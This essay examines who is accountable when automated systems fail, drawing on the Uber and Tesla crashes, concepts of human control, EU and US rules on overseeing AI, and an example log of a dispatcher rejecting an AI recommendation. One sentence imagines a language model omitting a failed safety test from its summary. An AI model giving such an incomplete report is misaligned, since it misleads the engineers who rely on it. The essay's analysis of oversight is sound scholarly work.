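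About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber gave this task to the driver, who occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. The NTSB considered the second person a layer of safety. This is plausible, although Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of students missed as many errors as students working alone. A colleague beside Vasquez would at least have seen her using a phone.

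Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

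By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had solved both technical problems and resumed testing with Volvo's braking switched on. It had also restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes suggest that Uber could have had the missing safeguards in place before the crash.

The NTSB found that Arizona's transport department also contributed to the crash by doing too little to oversee automated vehicle testing. It counted Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as another factor. But Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, so it had reason to design the car for them as well.

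### A guilty plea for the operator, no charge for the company

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The decision on charging Uber fell to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County, because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She asked the police for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

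So the next stage of the criminal inquiry focused on Vasquez's view of the road rather than on why Uber had one operator and no working emergency brake. Polk wrote the letter on 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her decision, since poor management isn't necessarily a crime.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she received three years of supervised probation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. The company avoided a trial at which its managers might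 have had to explain their decisions in public.

### A foot on the accelerator in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on a two-lane road with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It was a Level 2 system on the car industry's automation scale, meaning the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. Cruise control limited the speed to 45 mph on that kind of road.

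McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. This overrode cruise control, but the car continued to steer itself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the two sides disputed how much else the pedal had switched off, and disagreed in particular about automatic emergency braking.

In an ordinary override, a person takes back control and knows he has it. McGee had taken over the speed with his foot, but his hands had little to do. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning about them. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon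 and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

McGee had far more time than Vasquez. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, and at the braking rate from Tempe it would need about 140 feet to stop. His intervention time was therefore about

(1,000 − 140) ÷ 91 ≈ 9.5 seconds.

At 45 mph the driver would have had about 14 seconds, so pressing the accelerator cut his time by roughly a third. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then 150 feet from the point of impact, which left him about a tenth of a second to start braking.

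### One third of the fault

WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says there were two central questions at trial. The first was whether Autopilot's design was defective because it could operate in unsafe conditions and did too little to monitor the driver's attention. The second was whether Tesla's public statements suggested abilities the system lacked, which could justify punitive damages.

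The plaintiffs had strong evidence on monitoring. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. It also let drivers engage Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads.

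Tesla argued that the crash had "nothing to do" with Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it, according to Fortune (2025). McGee's testimony helped Tesla, because he said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he had also believed that it would stop for a parked car. A driver can accept full responsibility for the car and still misjudge what it will do when he looks away.

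Nobody could prove that McGee would have watched the road without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer usually notices within seconds that he has looked away too long, because the car drifts, and Autopilot may have removed that cue by steering for McGee.

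In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, about 82 per cent of the total. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled.

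An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case over a fatal crash, where the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this time the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon had not bought the car, read its warnings or agreed to supervise it. Blaming the driver could reduce Tesla's share of the fault, but it was no reason for Benavides Leon or her family to bear the loss.

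### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

The attorneys general of those three states sided with Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court bases that limit on the $42.6 million in compensatory damages that Tesla owes, it would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

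The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appears to still be pending.

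McGee's use of the accelerator is a good reason to give him most of the fault, as the jury did, but a weaker reason to give Tesla none. Tesla designed the pedal to override only some functions, so it had to consider what a driver would assume about the others.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's case may be an example of a *moral crumple zone*, a term used by Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches how people work with automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes Elish's 2019 description of an operator who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

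The criminal case in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Uber chose the braking delay, the single operator and the lax supervision, but only the operator was convicted. The Tesla verdict fits badly. Tesla tried to blame the driver, and the jury partly agreed, but Tesla still faces $243 million in damages. The difference may be partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, whereas a criminal court must decide whether each accused person committed a crime. Prosecutors would have needed a specific offence to charge Uber with.

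The people who blamed Vasquez have a good reply. She accepted a paid job that was mainly to watch the road. She had three weeks of training, knew that Uber prohibited phones, and would have had time to prevent the death if she had been looking. Nobody tricked her or gave her an impossible task. Someone who agrees to monitor a dangerous machine and then neglects to do it deserves blame, just as a lifeguard would for watching television on duty. The same applies to McGee, who knew that he had to keep watching the road.

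I would be a mistake to answer this by treating both of them as victims of automation.

Experiments on vigilance show that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Poor vigilance could excuse a few seconds of inattention, but it is a much weaker excuse for breaking a clear rule by streaming a show for a whole trip.

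Each operator is accountable for her own lapse, but the company is also accountable for running a system in which lapses predictably kill people. Suppose 100 operators each meet one hazard a year that the software can't handle, and each looks away 5 per cent of the time. The company can expect about five missed hazards a year without knowing who will miss them. Dismissing the operators who miss them won't change next year's number if their replacements look away just as often.

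A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but moral blame isn't a fixed total, so Vasquez's fault doesn't reduce Uber's. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against ending an inquiry once it has found a guilty operator, though it doesn't prove that the operator is innocent.

### Whether there was a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the *responsibility gap*, in which nobody deserves the blame. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that learns while operating can change the rules it follows, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. If it then causes harm, it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible.

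Tempe is a poor example of such a gap, because engineers could have predicted the effects of their design decisions. They had decided to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed, not to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and to delay braking. Machine learning may have contributed to the changing classifications, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that exact sequence. But Uber expected an experimental system to make mistakes, which was why it put an operator in the car.

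Matthias could reply that these were ordinary design errors and that future systems will have fewer of them. A system that retrains every day, like the cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested, comes closer to his case. But the people who deploy such a system know they can't fully predict it. They can limit what it may do or decide not to use it, so they can answer for choosing to run an unpredictable machine near other people.

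The Tesla case has even less of a responsibility gap. The dispute was about where Autopilot could operate, how it monitored drivers and what Tesla told customers, and people at Tesla had decided all three. In both crashes, enough people were responsible, and the difficulty was dividing the responsibility among them.

### Conditions for meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that *meaningful human control* requires more than a person who can brake, and set two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the whole system, including its people, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others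 may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is an obvious reason to slow down, but the software misinterpreted what it detected and the operator wasn't looking. Even after the software detected the danger, it delayed its response under a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. Vasquez understood her duty, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. Some of Uber's engineers must have known about the delay because they designed it.

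In Key Largo, the car detected the stop sign, the pedestrian and the Tahoe but did not respond to them. McGee would have responded if he had seen them, but he didn't. He only partly satisfies the tracing condition, because he understood that he was responsible but was apparently wrong about what the car could do. Tesla's designers knew more about the car's abilities, and the company's records showed that McGee kept ignoring warnings.

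The two conditions help explain how a system can be out of control while several people are still answerable for it, but they don't determine how much blame each person deserves. A company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a well-trained operator, so the condition is useful only if someone also checks whether that operator could have intervened in time.

### What carries over to control rooms

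Control rooms need the same calculation of intervention time. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact and Autopilot's last alert came 1.65 seconds before, both too late for a person to prevent the crash. An operating company that relies on operators to take over should measure how long they need, from the first alarm to the finished action, and compare this with the time a failure would leave them, because better training won't help if the alarm comes too late.

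Control room operators can also partly override automation. Suppose a grid operator sets one power station's output by hand while an autopilot manages the others. She may assume that the autopilot still keeps that station within its limits, even though her manual setting has switched that protection off. A display should show which functions she has taken over and which are still automatic. A single message when she makes the change may not be enough, since McGee still crashed 66 seconds after receiving a warning.

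Uber and Tesla both had records of driver inattention but did too little with them. Control rooms also log alarms, clicks and response times, and an operating company that never reads these logs may have to explain why after an accident. A company that collected less data to avoid this would have trouble showing that its operators were paying attention.

If an overloaded line can last 15 minutes, the dispatcher has more than 300 times as long as the 2.7 seconds in Tempe, so a five-second glance at a phone would rarely matter. She more often has trouble working out what is wrong. Vasquez only had to look through the windscreen to see that the software was wrong, but a dispatcher can't see an overloaded line 100 miles away and depends on measurements. FirstEnergy's operators had more than an hour in 2003 and still didn't understand what was happening.

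Control rooms often have several people on duty, so a colleague may notice what one operator misses. This protection disappears if the company cuts the team to save money or lets people rest during quiet hours. Uber's change from two operators to one resembles the night shift in Zurich before the Überlingen collision, when a single controller worked at two desks.

Air traffic controllers also need a professional licence, which a regulator can suspend, whereas Vasquez needed only an ordinary driving licence to operate an experimental car in Arizona. Licensing sets a standard of competence and allows penalties short of prosecution, but it can also make it easier to hold one person responsible for a failure that began with staffing.

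A grid company is also a different kind of buyer from McGee, a private customer who formed his beliefs about Autopilot partly from information on the car and probably from online videos. The company has engineers who can test a product before using it, so the supplier could argue that the company knew the product's limits and accepted them. That argument wouldn't necessarily work against an injured member of the public, and the EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product. The operating company would then have to explain to the victim why it chose the tool, and to its operator why it expected her to catch the tool's mistakes.

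## What regulators require of the human operator

Regulators can set duties for operators and their employers in advance, whereas courts decided who was accountable for the Uber and Tesla crashes after people had died. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems. The EU's AI Act will bind companies that make or use certain AI systems in critical infrastructure. Much older US nuclear regulations allow only licensed people to operate a reactor's controls.

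| | Joint guidance | EU AI Act | US reactor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding from December 2027 | Binding |
| Configuration | Advice preferred; caution with AI that acts | Any, if people can oversee and stop it | Licensed person at the controls; automatic systems only as part of the approved plant |
| Person | Trained to check AI output by other means | Competent, trained, with authority and support | Licensed by the regulator |
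| Record | Inputs, outputs and times, under a separate AI identity | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Not part of the rule on controls |

### The nine agencies' guidance

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

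The agencies treat AI that recommends differently from AI that acts. They suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing change management procedure, in which staff review, approve and record a change before making it. If an AI system recommends lowering a pressure limit from 9 to 8 bar, an engineer files a request, a colleague checks how the new limit would affect the rest of the plant, and a supervisor approves it before the operator enters the new value. The colleague may have information the software lacks, and the request leaves a record. But this can take days, and a dispatcher with an overloaded line has fifteen minutes. For urgent advice, a company would have to review the possible actions beforehand, as TenneT does with its monthly shortlist of plans.

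The agencies advise caution with AI that acts on the process because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They recommend limiting such control when no person is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest building in points where a person has to step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. Google's cooling system, which makes 288 decisions a day without approval, could meet this suggestion only if someone had chosen those points well.

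CISA and its partners also want companies to set thresholds for falling back to systems without AI, but let each company choose the values. Suppose a balancing forecast is normally wrong by up to 50 MW. With a threshold of 60 MW, operators would often have to take over, perhaps on their busiest days, while with one of 300 MW the AI might stay in control until much of the reserve had been used. Falling back also requires operators who can still do the job without AI. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills, and they recommend training staff to check its output against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves.

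Companies should also know how the false alarms compare in number with the true ones. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail this month. It flags 9 of those 10, but also 5 per cent of the 990 healthy ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 0.05 × 990) ≈ 15 per cent.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system finds 90 per cent of failures, but an engineer who has inspected twenty healthy generators in a row will still, understandably, start to doubt it.

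The advice on logs is that they should identify the AI separately from any human user or ordinary machine account. If an AI system opens a breaker through the dispatcher's account, the log will show that the dispatcher opened it.

According to the agencies, large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. This does not rule out tools like RTE's, in which a solver does the calculations and engineers decide. It is less clear how the agencies would view a language model that leaves a failed N-1 test out of its summary, since the model makes no decision itself but will probably lead the engineer who reads the summary to make the wrong one.

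The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they don't specify which humans. They do recommend giving data owners, model developers and users clear roles, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. The guidance is voluntary, and it is most detailed where the operator has the most time. Its worked examples concern software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, where a poor prediction doesn't need an immediate response.

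### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act's recitals describe it as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety but isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. AI that warns of a dangerous overload would probably qualify. An autopilot that buys balancing energy might not, because balancing is part of running any grid. GridOptions is harder to classify. Its plans protect lines by keeping them within their limits, and operators managed without them for decades, but the plans also save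 money.

A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) makes this assessment and must document it. The provider therefore has a reason to call its product a preparatory aid, even if dispatchers follow nearly all its recommendations.

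Air traffic control isn't on the list. Aviation has its own safety law, and EASA is using its levels of AI to work out the detailed requirements.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, though this exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. A private grid company could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and run it for years without being subject to the duties.

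### An overseer who can refuse and stop

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
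- decide in any particular situation not to use the output, or to disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name. Students whom Skitka and colleagues had taught about such errors still followed many wrong instructions, which suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider who adds a paragraph on automation bias to the manual will address the wording of Article 14 but have little effect on anyone's behaviour.

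The power to disregard the output "in any particular situation" seems hard to reconcile with binding advice. If a grid company required its dispatchers to carry out every recommendation from a high-risk system, they would be able to override the system but would not have the authority to do so. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" may leave room for exceptions. To justify one, a company would need to argue, as with TCAS, that people can rarely tell good advice from bad in the time available.

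Stopping the AI also doesn't necessarily make the process safe. Google's cooling plants can fall back on an older controller, but a grid dispatcher who switches off an advisory tool while a line is overloaded still has to deal with the overload, without the tool's help. The definition of a "safe state" for a grid therefore has to include whatever runs the grid after the AI is stopped.

The Act sets no minimum time for intervention. Uber's test car had a working stop control, but its alarm sounded too late for anyone to use the control. A court could reasonably hold that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that gives so little warning. It would help if the technical standards that will support the Act required providers to measure how long operators need to intervene.

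Article 26 requires the operating company, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Before using such a system at work, it must inform affected employees and their representatives. Under a similar rule, the FAA would have had trouble defending the short notice of SMART that some frontline workers reportedly got.

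The requirement for "support" could be the most valuable part of Article 26. Peter Nielsen, the controller in the Überlingen collision, had the competence and the authority but lacked support, as he was working at two desks with a faulty telephone. The Act gives no staffing numbers, though, so a company might claim to comply by naming one well-trained dispatcher who also has to watch four other screens.

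Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher. The Act sets no penalty for the employee who oversees the system, but national criminal law still applies, so a dispatcher could face prosecution after a fatal accident.

### Logs and the injured person

The Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for power grids, so the provider must work out which events matter. Providers and operating companies must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

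The Act lets people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI demand an explanation from the company that made the decision, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure. Someone hurt in a blackout would therefore have to get the facts from an investigator or through a court.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help with the second route. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered, but not that anyone was negligent.

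Suppose an AI system opens the wrong breaker, and a woman who depends on an oxygen machine at home is injured when the power fails. She sues the software supplier. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, including logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the supplier does not, the court presumes that the software was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's recitals extend it to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, so a supplier that neglects its logs could lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine.

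A log can also hurt her case. If it shows that the software worked correctly with an outdated breaker position from the grid company, the software would be harder to call defective. The log may also no longer exist. She generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. But the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, so a supplier might lawfully have deleted them in month seven. It is uncertain whether a court would then presume a defect, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

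The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a shop that closes for a day because of the blackout gets no compensation under it. Most defendants will be manufacturers, but a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the directive, so a grid company that writes its own autopilot could be one.

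The directive also treats the operator's mistake differently from Florida law. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. In Florida, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages because the jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault. If a European victim suffered €900,000 in damage, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe her all of it and could then try to recover part from the driver. Manufacturers therefore gain less under the directive by blaming the operator for failing to override the system.

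### Who may work a reactor's controls

Section 50.54 of the US nuclear regulations prohibits the company that runs a reactor from letting anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate its controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. The regulations define controls as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Reactivity describes whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. A separate section requires every operator to hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

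Under these rules, an AI system can advise the licensed operator but can't replace her, since only a person can hold the licence. The system can propose reducing power by 5 per cent, for example, and the operator can decide and make the change.

The rule still allows some automatic control. Reactors have long had automatic systems that regulate power or shut the reactor down, and regulators treat these as part of the plant's approved design rather than as unlicensed operators. A company could in principle propose an AI controller in the same way. It would have to show that the controller was safe, which for a system that learns would probably be much harder than satisfying section 50.54. An AI agent that worked through the operator's own screen would be harder to defend as plant equipment, because it would be doing work that the rule reserves for the operator.

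An approval configuration falls between these cases. If the AI prepares a power change and the licensed operator clicks to confirm it, the company could argue that she manipulated the controls. Her licence shows that she knows how the reactor behaves, but not whether she read the proposal before clicking.

Recent reforms have kept the licensing principle but relaxed it in places. The NRC (2026) published Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors, on 30 March. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes it as an optional third way for developers to apply for a licence. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* still reserves the controls for operators, but allows operators to be "generally licensed" at plants whose design doesn't depend on human action to limit an accident. These operators hold a licence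 under a general rule instead of applying to the NRC individually.

The larger change concerns load following, in which a reactor raises and lowers its output to match demand on the grid. Normally, a licensed operator must be monitoring the plant when someone uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Part 53 drops this requirement during load following if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter settings than usual can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety or that the equipment can't meet.

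So a control system, rather than an operator, may reject a request. Suppose a grid company's AI requests 95 per cent of full power from a reactor while a faulty pump limits it to 90. The reactor's control system has to reject the request, possibly while no operator is watching. This is probably safer than relying on someone who has watched a steady display all night. But the control system can reject the request only if it has data showing the pump fault, whereas an operator might have heard about it from the maintenance crew.

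The NRC lets automation enforce the limits in a Part 53 plant's licence, but a qualified person must decide when to depart from them. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. A senior operator or generally licensed operator must approve the departure first, though a certified fuel handler may do so once the plant has permanently closed.

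On 1 May the NRC proposed a Part 57 for very small reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The plants would have to hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material and meet a strict dose limit at the site boundary. The agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

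The NRC's 550-page proposal from July would rewrite much of reactor licensing. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes 17 of its main provisions, none of which changes who may operate the controls. One would let companies change some of their evaluation methods without NRC review if they have an acceptable programme for validating those methods and measuring their uncertainty. If a company used AI in such a method, its own staff might be the only people to examine it before use.

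The NRC is also revising Part 55, its rules for operators' licences, and lists planned changes in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported a further proposal on licensing and oversight that would also apply to existing plants.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

All these rules depend on a person catching at least some of the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argued that this reliance can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and raised two objections.

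His first objection is that people can't do what the policies require. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often override good advice. His second is that the policies let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and answer every criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Requiring human oversight makes the algorithm look safe without improving it. It also moves accountability from the officials and suppliers who chose and built the system to the staff who use it, a pattern that Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

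The FAA's defence of SMART, which rests largely on human review, fits this description closely. The joint guidance has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it predicts that AI will erode operators' skills but still relies on those operators when the AI fails.

The objection is weaker in other control rooms. Green was writing about government decisions such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, where it can take months to learn whether a decision was right, and sometimes no one ever does. A wrong switching action usually shows up in the line readings within seconds. Reactor operators also practise handling failures in simulators, while few officials who use risk scores have similar practice. People may be able to oversee the system in some control rooms, so the question needs to be examined separately for each one.

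Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Before putting an AI tool into use, a grid company might have to show the regulator how many planted errors its dispatchers catch in time in a simulator.

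Testing beforehand has limits of its own. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes a dangerous recommendation less than once in 10,000 times, a company needs about

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

recommendations without a single dangerous one. At 40 a day that takes just over two years. A simulation would be faster, but it would leave out whatever its designers had failed to imagine.

The best argument for keeping a legal duty on the operator as well is that some errors will survive any affordable test, and the operator may know something that nobody entered in a database. A legal duty can also give her grounds to resist her employer. Nielsen gave up his telephone lines when a manager asked a second time, but he might have held out if he could have pointed to a rule. And if the law didn't require an overseer, companies could remove the position to save on salaries.

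Green's argument allows for people in the decision, but he objects that regulators treat their presence as enough. It seems right to keep the duty but limit it to what tests show operators can do. If dispatchers catch 30 per cent of planted errors, the company should have to improve the tool or the screen before anyone holds a dispatcher to account for missing the rest. Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system could support this approach, but it doesn't expressly require tests with real operators.

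### New York's inventory

A regulator needs to know that a system is in use before it can judge the evidence for it. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to report on their use of AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by 16 November. After that, the companies must report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

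The order requires "a complete inventory" of AI uses in the companies' operations, as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The companies must also disclose their policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, lack of transparency, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and it sees a danger to the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

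The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition is broad enough to cover an autopilot that orders reserves, a program that predicts outages, and a chatbot that answers questions about bills. Most of the uses that the commission and the companies have named so far have little to do with controlling the grid. Utility Dive mentions forecasting outages and electricity use, analyzing drone images to manage vegetation, and helping to connect large customers. Con Edison, which serves New York City, also uses AI for customer service and to find equipment problems early.

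The inventory could reveal uses closer to the control room, but a list of protocols won't show whether they work. A company may have a sound written procedure for overriding its AI that operators don't have time to follow. The commission could learn more by asking how many recommendations each system made, how many the operators rejected, and how many later turned out to be wrong. It plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs, so it may still ask these questions.

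WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman have petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. It would cover the level of human oversight for each AI system. That information would at least distinguish systems that advise operators from those that act on their own.

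### A record of one rejected recommendation

None of these rules contains a form for recording a single decision, so the form below is invented. It records a case in which an AI system recommends that a dispatcher open a breaker. The action passes the system's simulation, but the dispatcher refuses to take it. The overload began at 14:02, and the line can carry it until 14:17.

"Named" means the rule or guidance mentions the field, and "implied" means a company could hardly meet a broader duty without it. The guidance is only a recommendation. The AI Act column assumes the system is high-risk, and the last column applies section 50.54 as if the dispatcher were a reactor operator.

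| Field | Example entry | Joint guidance | AI Act | § 50.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of recommendation | 14:02:10 | Named | Implied | No |
| AI system, under its own identity | Switching adviser, account AI-03 | Named | Implied | No |
| Software version | 4.2 | Implied | Implied | No |
| Input data | Line at 110%; breaker positions from 06:00 | Named | Implied | No |
| Recommendation | Open breaker B7 | Named | Implied | No |
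| Simulation check | Passed; highest loading 94% | Implied | No | No |
| What the screen showed | Proposal and green tick; no maintenance list | No | No | No |
| Who decided | Dispatcher 17 | Implied | No | Implied |
| Qualification | Trained on the tool in May | Implied | Implied | Named, as a licence |
| Decision and time | Rejected, 14:04:30 | Implied | Implied | No |
| Reason | Shift log: parallel line out since 13:40 | Implied | No | No |
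| Action taken instead | Power station told to cut output, 14:06 | No | No | No |
| Result | Line below its limit at 14:13 | No | Implied | No |
| Later review | Grid model lacked the outage; corrected | Implied | Implied | No |

The recorded reason and review show that the dispatcher caught an error in the grid model that the simulation could not detect. Without them, the company's log could still be adequate, but it would show only that she rejected a proposal that had passed its simulation and spent the company's money on a power station instead.

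No rule in the table covers what the operator's screen showed, although this determines whether she had a fair chance of spotting the problem. Her screen didn't include the maintenance list, and she found the outage only because she checked the shift log. If a colleague accepts the same proposal the next night, an investigator who knows what the screen showed will have a reason to look at its design before blaming him.

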